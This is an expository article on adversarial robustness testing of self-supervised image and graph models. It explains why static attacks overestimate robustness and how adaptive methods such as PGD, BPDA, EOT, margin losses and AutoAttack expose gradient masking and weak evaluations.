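# Adaptive versus static attacks in testing whether self-supervised models are robust

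## What a robustness claim says, and how a self-supervised model is attacked

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by searching for small changes to test inputs that cause errors, then reporting the model's accuracy on the altered inputs. That accuracy depends on the search as well as on the model. A *static* attack is not tailored to the model under test and may use, for example, random changes or changes worked out on another model. Testers design an *adaptive* attack for the specific model and any defence around it. Many published claims that self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data, are robust rest on static attacks, and in some cases the reported robustness shrinks or disappears under adaptive ones.

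### The budget and the worst case

For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ with true label $y$, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an input $x'$ that is close to $x$ but that $f$ does not classify as $y$. The perturbation budget sets how close $x'$ must be. For images, it usually limits the largest change to any pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). A budget of 8/255, common on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

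The attacker's budget is part of a robustness claim. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence state a threat model, which covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, because without one no experiment could properly contradict the claim. They concede that small pixel changes are a poor match for what real attackers do, but argue that these changes are still worth studying because a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

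With the budget fixed, robust accuracy has a clean definition, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, state as the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under *all* allowed changes. In symbols, with $\Delta$ for the set of allowed changes:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+a(x_i))=y_i]$$

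The left side is robust accuracy on $n$ test inputs. The bracket equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, so the minimum is 1 only if no allowed change causes an error. The right side is accuracy under some attack $a$, which a tester can measure. Here $a(x_i)$ is the change the attack produces for input $i$. That change belongs to $\Delta$, and the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any of its members, so the inequality holds for every attack, even a weak one.

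A tester who measures 60% accuracy under attack has learned that robust accuracy is at most 60%, and it could be as low as zero. A successful attack proves a weakness, but an attack can also fail because the search missed an adversarial example that exists. A tester who uses a weak enough attack will therefore report something close to the accuracy on clean data. Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for ordinary networks (for $\ell_p$ budgets it is NP-hard even with a single layer), and the lower bounds that certificates provide are often very loose.

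Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same argument in terms of loss instead of accuracy. They define a model's *obscurity* to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss that attack achieves. A good score alone does not show whether the model has few adversarial examples or has many that the attack fails to find, for instance because the gradients are misleading.

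Running several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, provided the tester combines the results input by input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the best attack for each image before averaging. If two attacks fool a model on different halves of the test set, its accuracy is 50% under each attack alone but 0% when the results are combined this way.

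The same problem affects comparisons between models. If model A keeps 60% accuracy under some attack and model B keeps 50%, A may still be less robust, since each figure is only an upper bound. Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, acknowledge this about their own rankings but still treat the upper bounds as informative about relative robustness. That seems reasonable when the attacks are strong and suit every model about equally well, and much less reasonable otherwise.

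### Knowing the model and attacking the model

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. Carlini and colleagues hold that a serious test should start by giving the attacker full knowledge of the model, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everybody knows how it works. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack because, as *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out, anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and look only at the loss.

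A tester can have this knowledge and still not use it in the attack, as a test of a 2017 defence shows. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) placed a denoising network in front of Inception v3, an image classifier. They trained the denoiser, without labels, so that the classifier responded to a denoised image as it did to the clean original. For their "white-box" test, they computed adversarial images with two gradient-based attacks on Inception v3 alone, leaving the denoiser out of the computation. They acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word for such attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already described this attacker as one with zero knowledge, who attacks the unsecured model without knowing that a defence is in place.

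Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the test with the denoiser included. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) through the denoiser and classifier as a single function. PGD is a standard attack that takes repeated steps to raise the classifier's loss and brings the perturbation back within the allowed budget after each one. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%. Uesato and colleagues also reached 0%, at a budget of 2/255, where the original kind of evaluation had given 75%. It was a mistake to read that 75% as white-box robustness. Neither result much diminishes the denoiser's win in a NIPS competition, where attackers had no access to the model, and Uesato and colleagues count the win as real progress in that setting.

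Knowledge and design combine freely, as the same denoiser can illustrate:

| | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | Follow the gradients of the bare classifier and ignore the denoiser | Follow the gradients through denoiser and classifier together |
| **Black-box** | Compute images on a different classifier and pass them on | Query denoiser and classifier together and adjust the image to the answers |

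The top-left attacker is arguably not white-box, since it overlooked half the system, but even an attacker who knows every component can run an attack that does not suit the defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of all of them, though nearly all had come with an evaluation described as adaptive. A common failing of these evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering what the new one required.

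The word "adaptive" has other uses, which can confuse readers who move between fields. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who collude, reserves it for attackers who change later queries based on the model's earlier outputs, and criticizes machine-learning papers for using it to mean only that the attacker knows about a defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* disputes another usage, in which "adaptive" meant running a fixed set of attacks and reporting the minimum. Many self-supervised models have no defence for an attacker to know about. Guerranti and colleagues call an attack on such models adaptive when it is white-box and can follow the particular representation the encoder has learned.

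### The encoder, the loss and the head

A self-supervised model usually has two parts. The *encoder* turns an input into a vector, called its *representation* or *embedding*, and learns to do this from unlabelled data by solving a task built from the data themselves. The *head*, a small classifier, then learns from labelled data to predict the class from the representation.

In contrastive learning, the family of methods that matters most here, the task is to recognise two altered copies of one input among copies of many others. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave the standard loss for it, InfoNCE. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, use a variant in their method SimCLR. They take a batch of $N$ images and make two copies of each by random cropping,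 colour distortion and blurring. The encoder maps each copy to a representation $h$, and a small projection network maps $h$ to a vector $z$. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The numerator contains the *positive pair*, the two copies of the same image. The denominator sums over all the other copies in the batch, which are the true partner and $2(N-1)$ *negatives* from other images. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count; when it is small, the negatives closest to $z_i$ dominate the sum. The fraction is the probability that a softmax classifier would assign to the true partner, and the loss is its negative logarithm.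 Training lowers the loss by pulling copies of one image together and pushing copies of different images apart. If all similarities were equal, the loss would be $\log(2N-1)$, about 9 for SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images.

After training, Chen and colleagues throw away the projection network and keep $h$. They freeze the encoder's weights and fit a linear head $Wh+b$ on labelled images. The resulting classifier reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, matching a standard ResNet-50 network trained on labels throughout. Other self-supervised methods don't use negatives. DINO, for example, trains one network to match the output of another. Researchers commonly test these methods the same way, by fitting a linear head to a frozen encoder.

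### Where an attacker can aim

The most direct attack targets the head's output. The attacker knows the label $y$ and searches within the budget for the $x'$ that maximises the classification loss of $Wf(x')+b$, where $f$ now stands for the encoder. The attacker can backpropagate through the head and encoder to the input even when the encoder is frozen, because freezing only stops updates to the weights.

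An attacker can also aim at the representation and leave the head out altogether. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, do this by maximising

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2 ,$$

the distance between the representations of the clean and the altered image. This needs neither labels nor any knowledge of the task, so a single altered image may upset every head that somebody has put on a shared encoder. The price is that distance is only a stand-in for error. A linear head prefers a wrong class $j$ to the true class $y$ when $(w_j-w_y)\cdot h+(b_j-b_y)>0$, where $w_j$ and $w_y$ are the rows of $W$ for those classes. Movement of $h$ at right angles to all such differences changes no decision, however far it goes, and a short step in the right direction may be enough.

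An encoder can appear robust when an attack targets its representation, yet fail when the attack targets the output of the head. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested a DINO encoder further trained to keep its representations stable under attack. With a linear head, it scored 0.91 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.73 under the attack on the representation. Under PGD aimed at the head's output, with the same budget of 8/255, it scored 0.02.

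Some systems put a defence, such as a denoiser, in front of the encoder to clean the input. The attack should then target the whole chain, and Tramèr and colleagues advise including such preprocessing whenever possible. An attacker may have only partial access to the defence. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of image compression as a defence, distinguishes a white-box attacker, who can compute gradients through the defence, from a grey-box attacker, who knows the defence is there and can run inputs through it but gets no gradients.

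### Graphs, and attacks before or after training

Several of the best-documented cases concern graphs instead of images. A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In Cora, a standard test set, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are citations. The *adjacency matrix* $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with $A_{ij}=1$ where an edge joins $i$ and $j$ and 0 elsewhere. A second matrix $X$ holds each node's own features, such as the words in the paper. A graph neural network works by *message passing*. Each layer combines every node's vector with those of its neighbours, often by a weighted average, and applies a learned transformation to the result. After two layers, a node's representation depends on everything within two steps of it. *Node classification* predicts a label for each node. *Graph classification* predicts a label for a whole graph, such as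 whether a molecule has some property, from a summary of all its nodes.

Each node's representation depends on its neighbours, so an attacker can change the prediction for a node by adding or removing edges, without touching its features. The budget is the number of edges $\Delta$ the attacker may change. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write this limit as $\|\tilde A-A\|_0\le 2\Delta$. The altered adjacency matrix $\tilde A$ may differ from $A$ in at most $2\Delta$ entries, two for each edge, because the matrix is symmetric. A *local* attack uses the budget on one target node, and a *global* attack tries to lower accuracy across the whole test set. Even in a graph as small as Cora, the attacker has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes to choose from.

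Timing matters too. In an *evasion* attack the model has finished training on clean data, its weights stay fixed, and the attacker alters what comes in afterwards. In a *poisoning* attack the attacker alters the data before training, so the weights themselves depend on the change:

$$\max_{\tilde A}\;\ell_{\text{attack}}(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A,X),y)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ell_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(\tilde A,X),y)$$

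Poisoning is harder for the attacker, who has to anticipate how training would turn out after each candidate change. It is a natural concern in node classification, where training and test nodes often belong to the same graph. Guerranti and colleagues test only evasion. They train the encoder without labels, freeze it, fit a linear head, and then alter the graph with both sets of weights held fixed.

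### Why self-supervision looked promising

Contrastive training could make an encoder robust because its loss trains the encoder to give nearly the same representation to an image and to its cropped, recoloured and blurred copies. An encoder that does this has learned to ignore alterations that don't change the image's content, and an adversarial perturbation is also such an alteration. The encoder also never fits its features to a particular set of labels, so it might rely less on the brittle cues that happen to predict those labels.

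Some evidence supports this. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Averaged over their attacks, the best of the seven lost 46% of its clean accuracy and the supervised network lost 55%. This lead is modest, and it narrows when the encoder is also trained for a new task. One of the seven did slightly worse than the supervised network.

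The gap in this reasoning is that the copies are random. Contrastive training makes the loss small on average over alterations that a program draws from a fixed set, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst change within the budget. The average loss can be low even if that worst change causes a very high loss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing even one failure. An attacker can instead follow gradients to search for a failure directly. For images, the training alterations also barely overlap with the changes the budget allows. A crop or a colour shift changes pixels by far more than 8/255, and no random crop resembles the faint, coordinated pattern that PGD produces, so even perfect invariance to the training alterations would not guarantee any robustness within the budget.

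Tests with fixed alterations repeat the omission at the evaluation stage. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) applied masks, corruptions and style changes to images and measured how often 36 vision models went from a correct answer to a wrong one. The average rate was 28.4% for self-supervised models and 34.3% for supervised ones, and the largest model of the self-supervised DINOv2 family had the lowest rate of all, 10.3%. Kowalczuk and colleagues put linear heads on two smaller DINOv2 encoders, and PGD reduced their accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.94 and 0.98 to 0.00. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things under the name of adversarial robustness. They also used different images and model sizes, and Zimmerli and colleagues set no perturbation budget.

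On graphs, random and adversarial changes can be compared more closely because they can share a budget. GCA is a contrastive method that trains on copies of a graph with some edges randomly removed, so its training already includes edge changes. Guerranti and colleagues measured its accuracy on Cora at 79.1% on the clean graph and 78.3% after random flips of 5% of the edges. When an adaptive attack chose which 5% to flip, accuracy was 61.6%. A supervised graph network without contrastive training lost about as little accuracy to the random flips, going from 77.6% to 76.6%.

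## Why a fixed attack overestimates robustness

Random changes do little harm because they aren't optimised to cause errors. More serious static attacks use an optimiser, but testers run it on another model, on only part of the system, or with an objective that suits the system badly. The resulting perturbations are weaker than the budget allows, so the model looks more robust than it is.

### The search behind most attacks

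Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of PGD, which became the standard test after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD starts at a random point $x_0$ within the budget and repeats one step:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i}L(x_i,y))\big)$$

$L$ is the attacker's loss, which should be large when the model is wrong. The sign of its gradient shows which direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ then clips any pixel that has moved further from its original value than the budget allows. This version is for limits on the largest pixel change; other budgets scale the gradient differently. The search can get stuck, so testers often restart it from several random points. The 2017 paper found that restarts often reached solutions of similar quality, which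 is some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case on the networks tested.

PGD works only if the tester differentiates the right function, gets a usable gradient, and chooses a loss whose increase brings the model closer to an error.

### A stand-in that relies on other features

A transfer attack differentiates the wrong function by design. A small example shows what this can cost. An input has three coordinates, a positive score is correct, and the attacker may lower one coordinate by up to 1.2. The stand-in scores the input by $4x_1+x_2$. The self-supervised model under test has an encoder $h=(x_1+2x_2,\;2x_3)$ and a head with weights $(0.5,\,2)$, so its score is

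$$0.5(x_1+2x_2)+2(2x_3)=0.5x_1+x_2+4x_3 .$$

At the input $(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ both models are right. The stand-in's gradient is $(4,1,0)$, so an attacker who works on the stand-in lowers $x_1$. The chain rule gives the gradient of the real model, through head and encoder together:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

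An adaptive attacker therefore lowers $x_3$, a coordinate the stand-in ignores.

| Change to the input | Stand-in's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Lower $x_1$ by 1.2 (transfer attack) | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| Lower $x_3$ by 1.2 (adaptive attack) | 4.5 | −1.8 |

The transfer attack fools the stand-in but barely affects the model, so a static test would wrongly rank the model as more robust. The model's score reaches zero after a change of $3/4=0.75$, while the stand-in's reaches zero only after a change of $4.5/4=1.125$. With a budget of 1, lowering $x_3$ would still fool the model, but no allowed change would fool the stand-in.

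Real networks share more features than these two do, and the strength of a transfer attack depends on how much they share. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even networks with the same architecture can develop quite different internal representations if they start training from different random weights. In their experience, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so a transfer test can seldom refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

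How robust a defended model appears can also depend on which stand-in network the tester uses to compute the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures and found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images, transfer much better than those computed on ordinary ones. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) built perturbations from self-supervised features, which beat rival transfer attacks on six defended ImageNet models by an average margin of 32.98%.

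Self-supervised models are a special case because many are built on a public encoder that an attacker can download. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers on top of 21 such encoders and attacked each one knowing only its original encoder, using PGD to lower the cosine similarity between the clean and altered representations. On average, this was nearly as strong as a white-box attack, and it beat a black-box attack, although the latter had only ten queries per image, which is very few. Other perturbations, computed on complete stand-in classifiers built from the same encoder, worked well when the target's owner had trained only new final layers, but much less well when the owner had retrained every weight. This fits the toy example, because a frozen encoder leaves the stand-in and the target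 with nearly the same features.

### A budget spent on changes the defence removes

An attacker can target the right classifier and still overlook a defence in front of it. Suppose the toy model gains a filter that resets $x_3$ to 0.5 before the encoder sees it. An attacker who follows the bare model's gradient keeps lowering $x_3$, and the score stays at 3.0 whatever the budget. An attacker who differentiates through the filter gets the gradient $(0.5,1,0)$ and lowers $x_2$ instead, and the model fails once $x_2$ has dropped by more than 3. The filter does improve robustness, raising the smallest harmful change from 0.75 to 3, but the static test would have made the model's robustness look unlimited.

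Filters that researchers have proposed often do worse than this one. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that compresses each image by keeping only its largest frequency components. Its inventors had computed adversarial examples on the classifier without compression, shown that compression neutralised them, and claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 pixels changed. But the compression is fully differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues could run the attack through it. The attack then needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to succeed, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

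Compression can also preserve some robustness under an adaptive attack. *Keep It Real* tested several compressors as defenses for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an attack budget of 8/255. With ordinary JPEG, accuracy was 60.8% when PGD did not account for the compression and 5.2% when it took gradients through a smooth version of JPEG. With a learned compressor that fills in realistic detail, accuracy was 57.4% under the non-adaptive attack and 21.2% under the best adaptive one. The paper concludes that realistic reconstruction is a genuine obstacle for attackers. However, those figures come from ten PGD steps, and 400 steps reduced the learned compressor's accuracy to 6.5% on a subset of 5,000 images. At the smaller budget of 4/255, its accuracy after 400 steps was 19.2%, compared with 7.7% for the same compressor set to low realism, so realistic reconstruction does seem to add some robustness.

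A static attack can also overestimate the robustness of defences that try to detect and reject adversarial inputs. It leaves traces that the detector has learned to recognise, and an attacker who knows about the detector can avoid leaving them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. One retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. It flagged 98.5% of the perturbed digits that Carlini and Wagner had computed on the original network. When they attacked the retrained network instead, they succeeded every time, and the average perturbation grew by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26 in Euclidean distance.

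Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than claimed even against a strong attack that wasn't designed to evade them. Under attacks designed for each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

The natural remedy is to differentiate through the entire system, but some systems return gradients that are useless for finding the errors that exist. This is called gradient masking, and a defence may cause it deliberately or by accident.

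If the toy model's filter instead rounded $x_3$ to the nearest 0.1, it would mask the gradient without protecting the model. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero, and the attacker again gets the gradient $(0.5,1,0)$. That gradient was accurate for the earlier filter, because $x_3$ had no influence on the score, but here $x_3$ still affects it. An attacker who trusts the gradient lowers $x_2$ by 1.2 and reduces the score only to 1.8. Lowering $x_3$ by the same amount would reduce it to −1.8, the same as with no defence.

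In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The paper sorts the causes of gradient masking into three groups and gives an attack for each.

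**Missing or wrong gradients.** These arise when a defence contains a step such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. The attacker runs the real defence $g$ on the way forward and, on the way back, swaps in a differentiable substitute. Many defences are meant to return an image close to the one they received, so the identity function is often a good enough substitute:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

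In the toy example, this restores the gradient $(0.5,1,4)$. The paper calls the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. The attack keeps the real defence in the forward pass because using the substitute in both passes worked far less well or failed.

One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Combined with adversarial training, its reported accuracy was 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). When the attack used a smooth substitute for the encoding, accuracy dropped to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding reduced robustness, probably because the network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened. There was already evidence of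 a problem in the original results, where perturbations transferred from another network left 67% accuracy, less than the supposedly stronger white-box attack did.

The clearest recent case is in *Keep It Real*. It concerns Hyperprior, a learned image compressor, again at 8/255:

| Attack on ResNet-50 behind Hyperprior | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| PGD on the bare classifier, ignoring the compressor | 27.2% |
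| PGD with the compressor's own gradients | 78.7% |
| BPDA with the identity as substitute | 3.2% |
| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compressor | 0.02% |

The attack with full access to the compressor's gradients had almost no effect, less than the attack that ignored the compressor. When the experimenters replaced those gradients with random noise, the results hardly changed. Differentiating through the whole system is therefore only a starting point, and a tester who stopped there would have reported near-perfect robustness.

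**Random gradients.** If a defence resizes the image at random or drops random pixels, a gradient computed for one draw of the randomness may be no help against the next. The attacker can instead average over many draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)]\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

One of the nine defences rescaled each image to a random, slightly larger size and padded it with a random border. In its original evaluation, an attack over a small, fixed set of size and padding combinations left 32.8% accuracy, and an attack over a larger set was dismissed as computationally impossible. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over freshly sampled combinations at each step, reduced accuracy to zero.

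Averaging gradients can also help separate false robustness from real robustness. ME-Net, a defence studied by Tramèr and colleagues, discards random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35% under BPDA alone, but fell to 15% when the attack also averaged 40 gradients. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the classifier without the reconstruction step and were surprised that they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. The classifier had not been trained on adversarial images, so training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made its features slightly more robust.

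EOT averages gradient estimates, which removes random scatter but cannot correct a fixed bias. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) exploits this limit in a defence against attackers who can only query the model. The defence shifts the apparent gradient in the same way each time, so an attack needs some other way to recover the true direction.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** are common when a defence runs a long optimisation loop on each input, because backpropagation then passes through the equivalent of a very deep network. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that a generative model can produce, was the one defence that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke only partly. They found adversarial images among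 the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged and so failed to stop. The real version searched imperfectly and altered those images, so they attacked it with BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

The two defences that did not rely on masking were adversarial training, which had the 47% accuracy mentioned above, and a variant of it that kept 15% accuracy at about half the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not refute the robustness claims for either.

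*Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, still lists gradient masking as an unsettled problem. It cites systems that clean images with a diffusion model, where testers had computed the gradients incorrectly. Masking can also occur in networks with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied ordinary networks that read marks on ballot papers. Many were so confident that they output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, which made the gradient of the loss exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic. Using a different loss solved the problem.

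### A loss that does not track mistakes

The usual choice for $L$ is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. Let $z_i$ be the classifier's raw score (logit) for class $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that it derives from those scores. For an input with true class $y$,

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log p_y,\qquad \nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}}=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i .$$

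When the model is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would work with tiny values, but a computer rounds them to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 could therefore stop the attack without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

Cross-entropy can also rank two candidate perturbations wrongly. With ten classes, one perturbation might leave the true class with a probability of 0.30 and spread the rest evenly, about 0.08 for each wrong class. Another might leave the true class with 0.45 and give 0.55 to a single wrong class. Cross-entropy is higher for the first (1.20 against 0.80), but only the second causes an error.

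The *margin loss* avoids this by comparing the true class with its closest rival:

$$L_{\mathrm{margin}}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$$

The largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit is positive exactly when the model is wrong, but it depends on the scale of the logits. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which cancels any rescaling, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR).

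One defence in their tests trains a network to place each class's features near a fixed centre and picks the class whose centre is closest. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.5% on clean images, 89.5% under PGD with cross-entropy, and 0.0% under a version of DLR aimed at specific wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues examined the same defence and found that the top logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The probability of a rival class is then around $10^{-87}$, far too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent. Their final attack used no logits. It moved the features straight towards the centre of each wrong class in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

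Tramèr and colleagues say an attack's loss should be *consistent*, meaning that a higher loss should always bring the attacker closer to success. If it isn't, even a perfect optimiser may fail. Another of their thirteen cases is a defence that has a separate detector for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The inventors' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which it could do by raising every detector's score equally, leaving the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one chosen wrong class relative to the highest of the others. Accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%, with the system set to reject 5% of clean inputs.

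Attacks on a self-supervised model's representation have the same problem. In the toy model with no filter, lowering $x_2$ by 1.2 and lowering $x_3$ by 1.2 both move the representation by a distance of 2.4, so an attacker who maximises distance has no reason to prefer either. But the first leaves the score at a safe 1.8, while the second lowers it to −1.8. The attacker would need the head's weights, 0.5 and 2, to distinguish them.

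A detector gives the attacker two aims at once, to change the class and to avoid rejection. Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious loss often makes such a defence look far stronger than it is. For one detector with output $Z_D$, positive for suspicious inputs, they treated "adversarial" as one more class, with its own logit:

$$z_{N+1}=(Z_D+1)\cdot\max_{j\le N}z_j$$

As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the enlarged classifier picks the extra class exactly when the detector would reject the input. A standard attack on this classifier can therefore optimize for misclassification and evading the detector at the same time, and it succeeded every time.

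### AutoAttack

Many of these failures result from a poorly suited loss, step size or algorithm. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers don't have to make these choices. It runs four attacks and counts the model as wrong on an image if any of them succeeds.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the targeted DLR loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn. Both start with steps twice the size of the perturbation budget and check progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and resume from the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't affect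 it. It makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. The variety of attacks mattered as much as the quality of each one. On the model where it did worst, PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind the best of the four attacks. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for PGD with DLR. Cross-entropy was, however, the strongest choice against randomised defences.

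AutoAttack has white-box access to the model, but its design is fixed, and Croce and Hein offer it only as a minimum test. The k-Winners-Take-All defence shows why. It keeps the largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss so jagged that gradients are valid only in a tiny neighbourhood. AutoAttack reduced one such network's accuracy under attack from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, mostly through Square Attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network with the same defence, averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image at every step, and reduced its accuracy from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The two results are only loosely comparable because the networks differ. Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that any automatic tool can replace an attack designed by hand.

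### Mixup Inference, an adaptive test that was too weak

Mixup Inference, another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, had already been tested by its inventors with an adaptive attack. That attack took the defence into account but failed because of what looks like a detail.

The defence never shows the classifier the image it received. It blends the image $x$ with $K$ other images $s_k$, chosen at random from those that the classifier assigns to a different class, and averages the logits:

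$$\hat z(x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}z\big(0.6\,x+0.4\,s_k\big)$$

The tests used $K = 15$. There were two reasons to expect blending to help. It shrinks any perturbation to 60% of its size, so a change of 8/255 reaches the classifier as 4.8/255. A perturbation computed at $x$ might also lose its effect once blending has moved the input far from $x$.

Without the defence, the underlying classifier, which had gone through a form of adversarial training, kept 42.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adding Mixup Inference appeared to raise this by 21 points, to 63.4%, when the perturbations were computed on the classifier alone. Under the inventors' adaptive attack, accuracy was about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues saw the small gap between 63.4% and 57% as a warning, because an attack that accounts for the defence should normally do much better than one that ignores it.

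The source code revealed the cause. The attack ran PGD several times on the same image, each time producing a complete perturbation, and then averaged the perturbations. Each of those searches had largely failed on its own, and there is little reason to expect the average of several failed perturbations to succeed. (The paper's appendix described something else, a single search with averaged gradients, but the code did not do that.)

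Tramèr and colleagues moved the averaging inside the search. At every step they drew new images to blend with, ran the complete defence, and backpropagated through it:

$$\nabla_x\hat z(x)=\frac{0.6}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla z\big(0.6\,x+0.4\,s_k\big)$$

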